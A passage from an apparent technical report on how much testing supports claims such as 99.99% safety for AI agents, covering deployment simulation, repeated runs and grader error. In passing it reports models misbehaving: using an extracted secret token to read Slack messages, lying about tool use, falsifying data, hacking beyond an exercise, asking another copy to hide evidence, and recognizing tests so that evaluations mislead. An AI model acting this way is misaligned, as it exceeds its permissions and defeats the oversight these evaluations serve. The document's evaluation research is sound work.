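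Butler and Finelli found one exception, systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight computer is so hard to test because it handles ten or more inputs a second, and it could fail on any of them. If a system received one input a day and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need an average of only 1.3 years of testing to see a failure at the same required reliability. Butler and Finelli set this exception aside because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and because somebody has to check each answer, which can take longer than producing it. Such systems also fell outside their subject, software that controls machines in real time.

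### Why 1 in 10,000 became the practical limit

Rushby puts the limit of feasible random testing at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, and gives a reactor protection system as an example of the method in use. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the software for shutting down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. This system was unusually convenient to test because the software normally resets after each shutdown, so one test does not affect the next. The right response is also nearly always obvious, since every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down.

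Even so, the evidence fell short of the original target, which according to Littlewood was a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Experts who looked at all the evidence, including analysis of the program itself, agreed that it supported only 1 in 1,000. A reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. The plant also had a much simpler backup system without software.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explicitly limits claims for a single computer-based safety system to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) treats this as the best claim anyone can currently justify, but allows that better engineering might change this. ONR asks for about 46,000 tests without a failure to support the figure at 99% confidence, while about 7,000 are enough for a best estimate, at 50% confidence.

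Tests of physical equipment are slow and expensive. Kuball reports that testing a set of motor protection relays cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about six months, including analysis. The aim was to show a failure rate below 1 in 100, a target a hundred times less strict than 1 in 10,000.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that other writers credit them with a numerical limit on what testing can demonstrate, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They never meant to set one. They had shown how much testing each claim needs and left readers to judge whether that much testing was feasible. They still think that some requirements are far beyond what anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into use. But they also say that very long tests have become possible, because faster, cheaper computers can run the software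 on an emulator in place of the real equipment. In their view, the main doubts then shift to the *test harness*, the software that feeds in the test cases, and to the *oracle*, which decides whether the answer was right.

The nuclear industry has since considered larger tests of this kind. For a new British reactor design, the vendors EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the actual equipment and possibly 50,000 on a simulator, according to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*.

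### What cheap runs of AI software change

An AI agent is much closer to Butler and Finelli's exception than to a flight computer. The company makes its claim per conversation, and it can start new copies of the agent at any time. If a test conversation lasts a minute, 29,956 of them take about three weeks one after another, or half an hour with 1,000 copies running at once. Each copy can begin with no memory of earlier conversations, much as the reactor software resets between emergencies.

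So the limits on the number of copies and on calendar time largely disappear, and money takes their place. Suppose a test conversation costs 5 cents. (The price is only an illustration.)

| Claimed limit | Clean conversations for 95% confidence | Cost at 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $1,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | about $150,000 |
| 1 in 365 million | about 1.1 billion | about $55 million |

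The last row shows the rate at which a system handling a million conversations a day would leak once a year. At this price, many companies could afford to test for two more nines than the traditional limit, but few could afford four or five more.

Checking the answers is harder to speed up. If a person needs two minutes to read each conversation, the 29,956 conversations take about 1,000 hours, and the 3 million take 100,000. The company can have another model read them, but then its evidence is limited by how well that model spots rare leaks. A stranger's order number in the middle of a long, polite message is harder to recognize than a reactor's failure to shut down.

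More computing power doesn't make the test cases more realistic either. The company will probably use a program to simulate customers. If the simulated customers never ask about an order placed by someone else in the household, and those requests cause the leaks, a million conversations without a leak will be no more reassuring than a thousand. The calculated bound on the leak rate will keep falling as the company adds tests, even though the real rate stays the same.

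Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the failure probability stays the same. Butler and Finelli noted that if it changes while a system runs, testers need more tests, because they must measure it at each stage. An agent may be more likely to leak late in a long conversation, so the test conversations must be as long as real ones. The probability can also change when the company installs a new model. If the company installs one every month and relies on testing alone, it needs another 29,956 clean conversations every month.

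## Draw the test cases from real use

A run of tests with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate for the mix of cases the tester draws from. That bound applies to customers only if the mix matches how they use the system.

Suppose 1% of the customer-service agent's real conversations concern shared accounts, and the agent leaks data in 1 in 50 of those and in no others. Its real leak rate is 1 in 5,000, twice what the claim allows. A test of 29,956 real conversations would find at least one leak more than 99% of the time. But if only 1 in 2,000 test conversations concerns a shared account, the leak rate in the test is 1 in 100,000, and the agent has a 74% chance of passing.

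A tester can limit this error by comparing each type of request's share of real use, p, with its share of the test, q. If f is again the share of such requests that fail, the real failure rate is

Σ pf = Σ (p ÷ q) × qf,

summed over all types. This is at most the largest value of p ÷ q times the failure rate in the test. In the example the largest ratio is 1% ÷ 0.05%, or 20, and the real leak rate is indeed 20 times the rate in the test. If every type of request is at least half as common in the test as in real use, the real rate is at most double. If the test leaves out a type completely, the ratio is infinite and the test sets no limit at all. (All this assumes that the test cases within each type are typical of that type.)

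### Where test cases can come from

A company has several possible sources of test conversations, and each differs from future use in its own way.

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the previous release | Real requests in their real proportions | No reactions to the new release |
| Beta test or other limited release | Real customers talking to the new release | Failures harm real people, and volunteers may be unusual |
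| Public chat data | Outside testers can use it | Other users, other products and often old conversations |
| Simulated customers | Any number of complete conversations | The simulator decides what customers ask and how they word it |
| Written scenarios | Can cover a serious danger that has never occurred | Limited to what the writers thought of, in no natural proportion |

A limited release gives the most realistic evidence, but slowly. If the company sent 1% of its 10,000 daily conversations to the new release, it would need about 300 days to collect 29,956 conversations. An agent exactly at the limit would leak data about three times in that time.

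Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, describe how the bank Nubank uses simulated customers to test the agents that help people with their bank cards. They argue that staff who write test cases can miss situations that real customers run into, and that live trials expose customers to the agent's mistakes. In the simulations, a language model plays the customer, and invented results replace those from the bank's real systems. For each of four versions of an agent that had already served customers, the researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. The versions' average scores on five pass-or-fail measures in the simulated conversations were highly correlated with those in the real ones.

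Nubank uses the simulations to decide which new versions deserve a live trial, which doesn't require reproducing the real figures exactly. A claim of 99.99% needs much stronger evidence, because a leak that happens in 1 out of 10,000 conversations has only a 2.5% chance of appearing in 250. The invented results would also hide any fault in the bank's own systems, such as a lookup tool that returned the wrong customer's record. Alcobaça and colleagues recommend keeping simulations that imitate the normal mix of requests separate from those that probe a suspected weakness.

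### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI starts from its logs instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method in which a new model continues conversations that users had with an older one. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
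2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and count how many replies show it. The share is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

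The company with the customer-service agent could take a conversation in which a customer has just asked release 11 about a missing parcel, and let release 12 answer. When removing personal details from the logs, it would have to be careful to keep whatever causes the failures. If leaks happen because two customers share an address, replacing every address with a random one would stop the test from reproducing them. The company could instead give both customers the same invented address.

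The method measures failures per reply, so if each conversation has eight replies and a leak affects only one of them, the company's limit becomes one leak in 80,000 replies. To support its claim at 95% confidence, the company would then need to replay about 240,000 replies, each from a different conversation, and find no leaks.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations recorded between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine kinds of misconduct, such as inventing search results. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Their rates therefore describe only the rest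 of ChatGPT's use, and a claim that covered business customers would need other evidence.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehavior in each of the three later releases. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

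The high correlation mostly shows that the method can tell common misbehavior from rare misbehavior. A method whose forecasts were all five times too low would have a perfect correlation on this scale, but a company that relied on it would have five times as many failures as it expected. The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 are more informative. Here are five of the 20, in cases per 100,000 replies.

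| Misbehavior | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly warned that lying about tools would triple. But it was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast predicted that the rate of calculator hacking would fall, but it tripled.

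An ordinary confidence bound would not have protected against that error. Three cases in 200,000 replies, which is close to the forecast rate, give a 95% upper bound of about 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times higher. The bound allows for chance variation in the sample, but not for differences between the simulation and the real product.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods. One was failure-seeking testing with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence. In real use, though, disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The test rates were about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and 1,200 times for violence, so no single correction factor could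 convert both into real failure rates.

Challenging prompts did poorly even at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the kinds of harmful content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases (92%) and challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were on extremism, where every model scored perfectly, so the test could not show any change. In real use, extremist content became about 18 times as common between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

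These numbers are small, and nine of the 13 cases come from releases that the researchers studied in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20, 2026. That was more than a month after release, but they had not yet looked at the results, so the new forecasts were still a fair test of the method.

The other simple method was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was no more accurate overall. It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The simulation is still useful as a warning, since a method that assumes no change can never predict an increase.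 But the last release's real failure rate deserves at least as much weight when a company estimates the next release's rate.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated product differs from the real one (*environment error*) or because users send different messages after the release (*prompt error*). Williams and colleagues separated these errors by having GPT-5.4 replay conversations from both the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

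When GPT-5.4 replays conversations from its own release, the messages are the ones users sent it in real use, so any difference from its real failure rate must come from the environment or from chance. The difference between its failure rates on these conversations and on the older ones then shows the effect of the older messages. The two errors multiply, so they can offset each other. If the environment halves the failure rate and the older messages double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

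The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed it. Before trusting a simulation, the customer-service company could run the same check by replaying release 11's own conversations with release 11. Leaks may be too rare for a useful comparison, but the company could compare the rates of a more common failure, such as wrong answers about delivery dates.

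Prompt error was smaller here, but the four releases were fairly similar products. It could be much larger after a major new feature, or in a different season. Misbehavior rates also varied within a single release, and for many kinds of misbehavior they varied more within a release than between releases. Some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. The researchers had drawn conversations from long periods, and they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

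### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside testers rarely have access to a company's logs. To see how well testers could do without those logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats.

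Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are accurate enough to give a rough idea of which failures are common, but not to tell a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 5,000, and an outsider would not know whether a forecast was too high or too low.

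WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies'. It contains little that resembles a customer-service agent looking up accounts. An outside tester of such an agent would need at least a summary of the company's logs showing how often customers make each type of request.

### Replaying conversations when the agent can act

An agent with tools is harder to replay, because its next step depends on what the tools return. Letting an untested agent work on real accounts could cause the leaks the test is meant to predict. But if the tester replaces the accounts with crude imitations, the agent may behave differently.

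Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. The imitating model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only versions of network services. To check the realism, the researchers asked another model to tell a real run from a simulated one. The judging model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it.

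OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehavior in 34 runs by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe misbehavior meant actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one case, Astra extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

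Astra's rate was about 1 task in 1,600, roughly half of Sol's but well above the 1 in 10,000 that 99.99% allows. The monitor found no cases at its highest severity level, in which the action forms part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, that supports an upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 tasks for such cases, if the monitor would have recognized them. OpenAI warns that its staff use the model differently from outside customers, so the results don't directly measure safety in public use.

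### When the model recognizes a test

Even a perfectly representative set of messages can give misleading results if the model behaves differently during tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested.

Suppose an agent never leaks when it recognizes a test, but leaks in 1 out of 1,000 conversations otherwise. If it recognizes every test, it will pass any number of test conversations. An agent that never leaks will pass them too, so the result can't show which agent the company has. If the agent recognizes 99% of the tests, only about 300 of 29,956 conversations show how it behaves with real customers, and 300 clean conversations support a limit of only 1 in 100. The tester can't calculate even this weaker limit without knowing how many tests the agent recognized.

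Most tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

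The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about tests while working. Such remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in alignment tests, which check whether the model acts as its developers intend, and in 0.018% of real conversations. Broader reasoning about graders or monitoring appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations.

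Replayed conversations came much closer to real use. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, and the replayed and real rates were within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures. This strongly supports starting from logs, because people who write tests by hand find it hard to avoid every clue that the model is being tested.

Newer results are less reassuring. When OpenAI replayed coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's own habits rather than a flaw in the simulation. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's comparison of real and simulated runs, where the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol on just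 the tasks where neither had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That helps, but a model could still recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its own results. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of runs at one setting and 51% at a higher one. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model mentioned being tested so often and Apollo had only a few days to test it.

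A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse than it would in real use, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a measured failure rate too high as well as too low. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

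Better results from a newer model can be a reason for concern. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which a model tried to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehavior. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks testers can't settle this by testing a model before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra.

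### Failures too rare or too new for the logs

A representative sample contains few rare failures, by design. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%.

It would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The customer-service company, which has 10,000 a day, would need more than eight years to record that many. It could replay each conversation several times, which gives random failures more chances to occur but adds no new kinds of request. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages in its own experiments, and it still relies on failure-seeking tests for rare and severe dangers.

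The search for unlisted kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. The researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that any new kind occurs in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. A kind that occurred at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, and almost certainly at least ten times. But the calculation assumes that the search always catches any kind that appears ten times, and the evidence for this is thin. In a retrospective check, the search did find calculator hacking, the only new kind of misbehavior the researchers knew of in these releases, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

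Old conversations also can't show how customers will use a new ability. The fourth version of Nubank's card-delivery agent gained tools to look up and change a customer's registered address. A tester who replayed conversations with the third version would see few customers asking for a change of address, and none responding after the agent had made one. If the customer-service company gave its agent the same ability, a stranger might persuade it to send someone else's parcel to a new address. The company would have to write those test cases itself, and it could not use its logs to estimate how often such requests would come.

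## Repeat the runs and grade the outcomes

Even when the test cases match real use, 30,000 passes can provide far less evidence of safety than 30,000 independent, correctly graded tests would. Many of the runs may repeat or closely resemble one another, and the grader may have marked some leaks as safe.

### What a single run misses

A model that chooses its words partly at random can answer a prompt safely many times before it fails. A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the probability that a single run on it produces the failure. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, one run will almost certainly look safe.

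In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much a single run can miss. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details. The requests were not worded to get around the models' safety training. Another model graded the answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
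|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer over repeated runs, not the share of answers that were harmful. A model that answered each of these requests safely 99.99% of the time would still give at least one harmful answer to about 63% of them in 10,000 runs. Repeated runs are still needed, because a single run can't distinguish a request that the model always refuses from one that it answers once in a few thousand tries. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, tied on single runs but were ten percentage points apart after repeated runs.

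Some of the increase may come from differences in sampling and from grading errors. The models always picked the most likely next word in the single runs, but chose partly at random in the 10,000 runs. The grader also had 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of the requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if the model never gave one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model graders make mistakes.

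Rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability. The researchers had a model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training, and estimated the new probabilities by importance sampling, which needs far fewer runs. For Phi-4, the most harmful rewording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the probability from about 1 in a million to 19%.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

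*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tests whether leading models get easy questions right every time. It contains 136 families of four closely related questions. More than half involve an image. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People who tried one question from each family got 91% right, usually taking about a minute per question.

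The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer correctly in all 16 runs, four on each of the four questions in a family. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 92.4%, give or take 4.3 points. It answered correctly in 97.8% of single runs.

If every run failed independently, a model that scored 97.8% on single tries would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Astra did better because its failures were concentrated on the same questions. On an average question, it had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries and a 97.5% chance of four right answers, so nearly all the questions it got wrong, it got wrong every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, had an 83.6% chance of at least one right answer in four but only a 52.6% chance of four. A tester would therefore learn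 much more from repeating the questions with Gemini than with Astra, where repeats would reveal almost nothing new.

A small gap between models on single tries can become a large one when they must succeed on every try. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below Astra on single tries and 29.4 points below when all 16 tries had to succeed, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

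None of these figures is a failure rate for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a small group of models had failed, although they finished collecting them before 16 of the 18 tested models came out. The exam does show that a model can answer most easy questions correctly almost every time and still reliably fail a few.

### How consistent agents are

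Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also found inconsistency in agents. They ran each task five times with each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the customer-service tasks, they used 165 general-assistant tasks, many of which required web searches or work with files.

The paper's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It also scores 1 if the agent fails all five, so a perfect score doesn't mean the agent can do the task. Scores were low across the models, including the newest. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again.

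Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the ability to predict success, rose only a little. Reliability improved more in customer service than in the general tasks. Agents mostly recovered from technical faults such as timeouts, but several did noticeably worse when users phrased the same request differently. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* suggests this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

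The researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it, but runs still differed because of effects such as tiny rounding differences and changes in server load. So even if the company with the customer-service agent chooses a "no randomness" setting, it can't assume that one run per conversation shows everything the agent might do.

### How many tests the runs are worth

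If a tester runs n prompts m times each, the *effective number of tests* is

nm ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another, and 1 if every run of a prompt ends the same way. The denominator is the *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to AI systems that classify texts when several of the texts come from the same writer.

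Suppose the company runs 3,000 prompts ten times each and finds no leak. If r is 0.5, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to 30,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 5,450, independent tests. The 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is then about 0.055%, instead of the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would support. The table shows other ways to allocate the same 30,000 runs.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.9 | 95% bound if r = 0.5 |
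|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0.010% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 10,714 | 0.020% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 15,789 | 5,455 | 3,297 | 0.055% |
| 300 | 100 | 2,752 | 594 | 333 | 0.50% |

However often the company repeats its prompts, the effective number of tests never exceeds n ÷ r. With 3,000 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 6,000.

The formula is exact for the variance of a measured failure rate, but only approximate for a test with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls it a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the elicitation probability follows a smooth distribution across prompts. For the company's 3,000 prompts, with an average leak rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean result under that model is equivalent to about 8,800 independent tests. If the leaks instead came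 from a few prompts that each failed half the time, it would be equivalent to just under 6,000. The simple formula gives a lower number than either, so it is conservative. The loss is still large, though, because in the second case an agent exactly at the limit would pass the company's test 55% of the time, when it should pass only 5%.

Evaluators have to estimate the correlation between runs of the same problem from data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At the median, 495 runs give about as much information as 125 independent tests. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. Compared with one run per problem, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence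 interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues warn that the correlation could be lower in settings with more randomness than theirs, which had relatively little.

Asking related questions can give much more information than repeating the same one. For the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between questions in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20. Four such questions give about as much information as 2.5 to 3.1 independent tests, while five runs of one programming problem give about as much as 1.3. The company would therefore usually learn more from 30,000 different conversations than from repeats of 3,000.

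Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive, for example because staff must build a realistic set of customer records for each one. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a run, the formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper for the best number of runs comes to

√(c(1 − r) ÷ r).

With r at 0.5 and prompts that cost 25 times as much as a run, the best number is five.

A company whose agent never leaks during the test can't measure the correlation between leaks. It could measure that of a more common failure, such as wrong delivery dates, but leaks may be more strongly correlated. The cautious choice is to assume that r is 1 and count each prompt once. The 3,000 prompts then support a bound of about 0.1%, ten times the limit in the claim.

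Conversations can also be related without sharing a prompt. If a program writes 30,000 conversations from 200 templates, the company should treat each template as a group, because one template may trigger the same fault every time. If the groups differ in size, using the average size is a reasonable approximation.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that somebody recognizes every leak. With a million conversations to check, the grader will usually be another model. Suppose 100 of the conversations contain a leak, the most the company's claim allows. Suppose also that the grader catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations.

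| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are real leaks. If the company used the share of flagged conversations as its failure rate, it would report 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate. This problem is hard to see from the grader's overall accuracy of 99.90%, though a grader that never flagged anything would be right on 99.99% of conversations.

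The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which two researchers devised for disease screening, removes the expected effect of both kinds of error:

true rate = (a − f) ÷ (s − f).

Here a is the share of all conversations the grader flags, s is the share of real failures it catches, and f is the share of safe conversations it flags (its false-alarm rate). In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.0001, the correct answer.

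This works only if the company knows the false-alarm rate extremely well, because the top line subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the company believed the rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, it would estimate 211 leaks in the million conversations, more than double the true number. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, it would estimate minus 11. An error of 0.01 percentage points is as large as the failure rate it is trying to measure. Errors in s matter much less. If the company assumed that the grader caught 80% of leaks instead of 90%, it would estimate 113.

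To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company would need to test the grader on about 384,000 conversations that it already knew to be safe. Even then, the estimate could fall anywhere from below zero to about 211. The false-alarm rate may also change with the mix of conversations, since a grader is more likely to make a mistake when two customers share a surname than when a parcel is late.

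OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior faced this difficulty. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade every case, and they note that its verdicts may be imperfect. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would account for more than half of the forecast. They also used GPT-5 to measure the actual rate, so a steady false-alarm rate would raise the forecast and the measured rate by the same amount. A close match between the two therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 graded correctly.

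Grading the same conversation several times with one model helps little, because a model that misreads it once will probably misread it again. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times on VerifyBench, a set of grading tasks. Ratings of the same item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

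### Have people check the flags and some of the rest

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. Reading the 1,090 flagged conversations takes about 36 hours at two minutes each. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 90 leaks, and the company no longer needs to estimate the false-alarm rate.

The ten missed leaks are harder to find because they lie among almost a million conversations that the grader passed. Reviewers must also read a random sample of those. A small sample can expose a grader that misses many leaks, but it can't confirm that the system is safe in 99.99% of scenarios. If reviewers read 3,000 conversations, which takes 100 hours, they will probably find no leaks. By the rule of three, that result still allows about 1,000 missed leaks in the million. To lower that limit to ten, they would need to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a leak, which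 would take 10,000 hours.

The company could check the grader with less work by planting leaks. It would insert another customer's details into 300 test conversations and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 270, the catch rate is probably between 86% and 93%, and the 90 confirmed leaks suggest a total of about 100. But planted leaks may be easier to spot than real ones. For example, staff might paste in a complete address, while the agent might mention only which floor the neighbor lives on.

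A clean test must also be longer if the grader misses some leaks. If the grader catches 90% of leaks and reviewers dismiss every flag as a false alarm, the company needs about 33,300 independent conversations to support its claim, instead of 29,956. With a catch rate of 50%, it needs about 59,900. These figures are correct only if the company knows the catch rate and that rate applies to the kinds of leak the agent actually produces.

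Under the claim's definition of a leak, an ordinary program can do part of the grading for this agent by searching every message for values that appear only in another customer's records. It will find an exact order number more dependably than a language model, but it may miss a phone number written out in words. The company should therefore use a model as well and have people review the messages that either one flags.

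### Wrong answer keys

Sometimes the grader applies its instructions correctly but the test contains errors. If 1 question in 1,000 has a wrong reference answer, a perfect system will score 99.9%, so nobody can use the test to support a claim of 99.99%. A system that makes the same mistake as the answer key will get credit for a failure.

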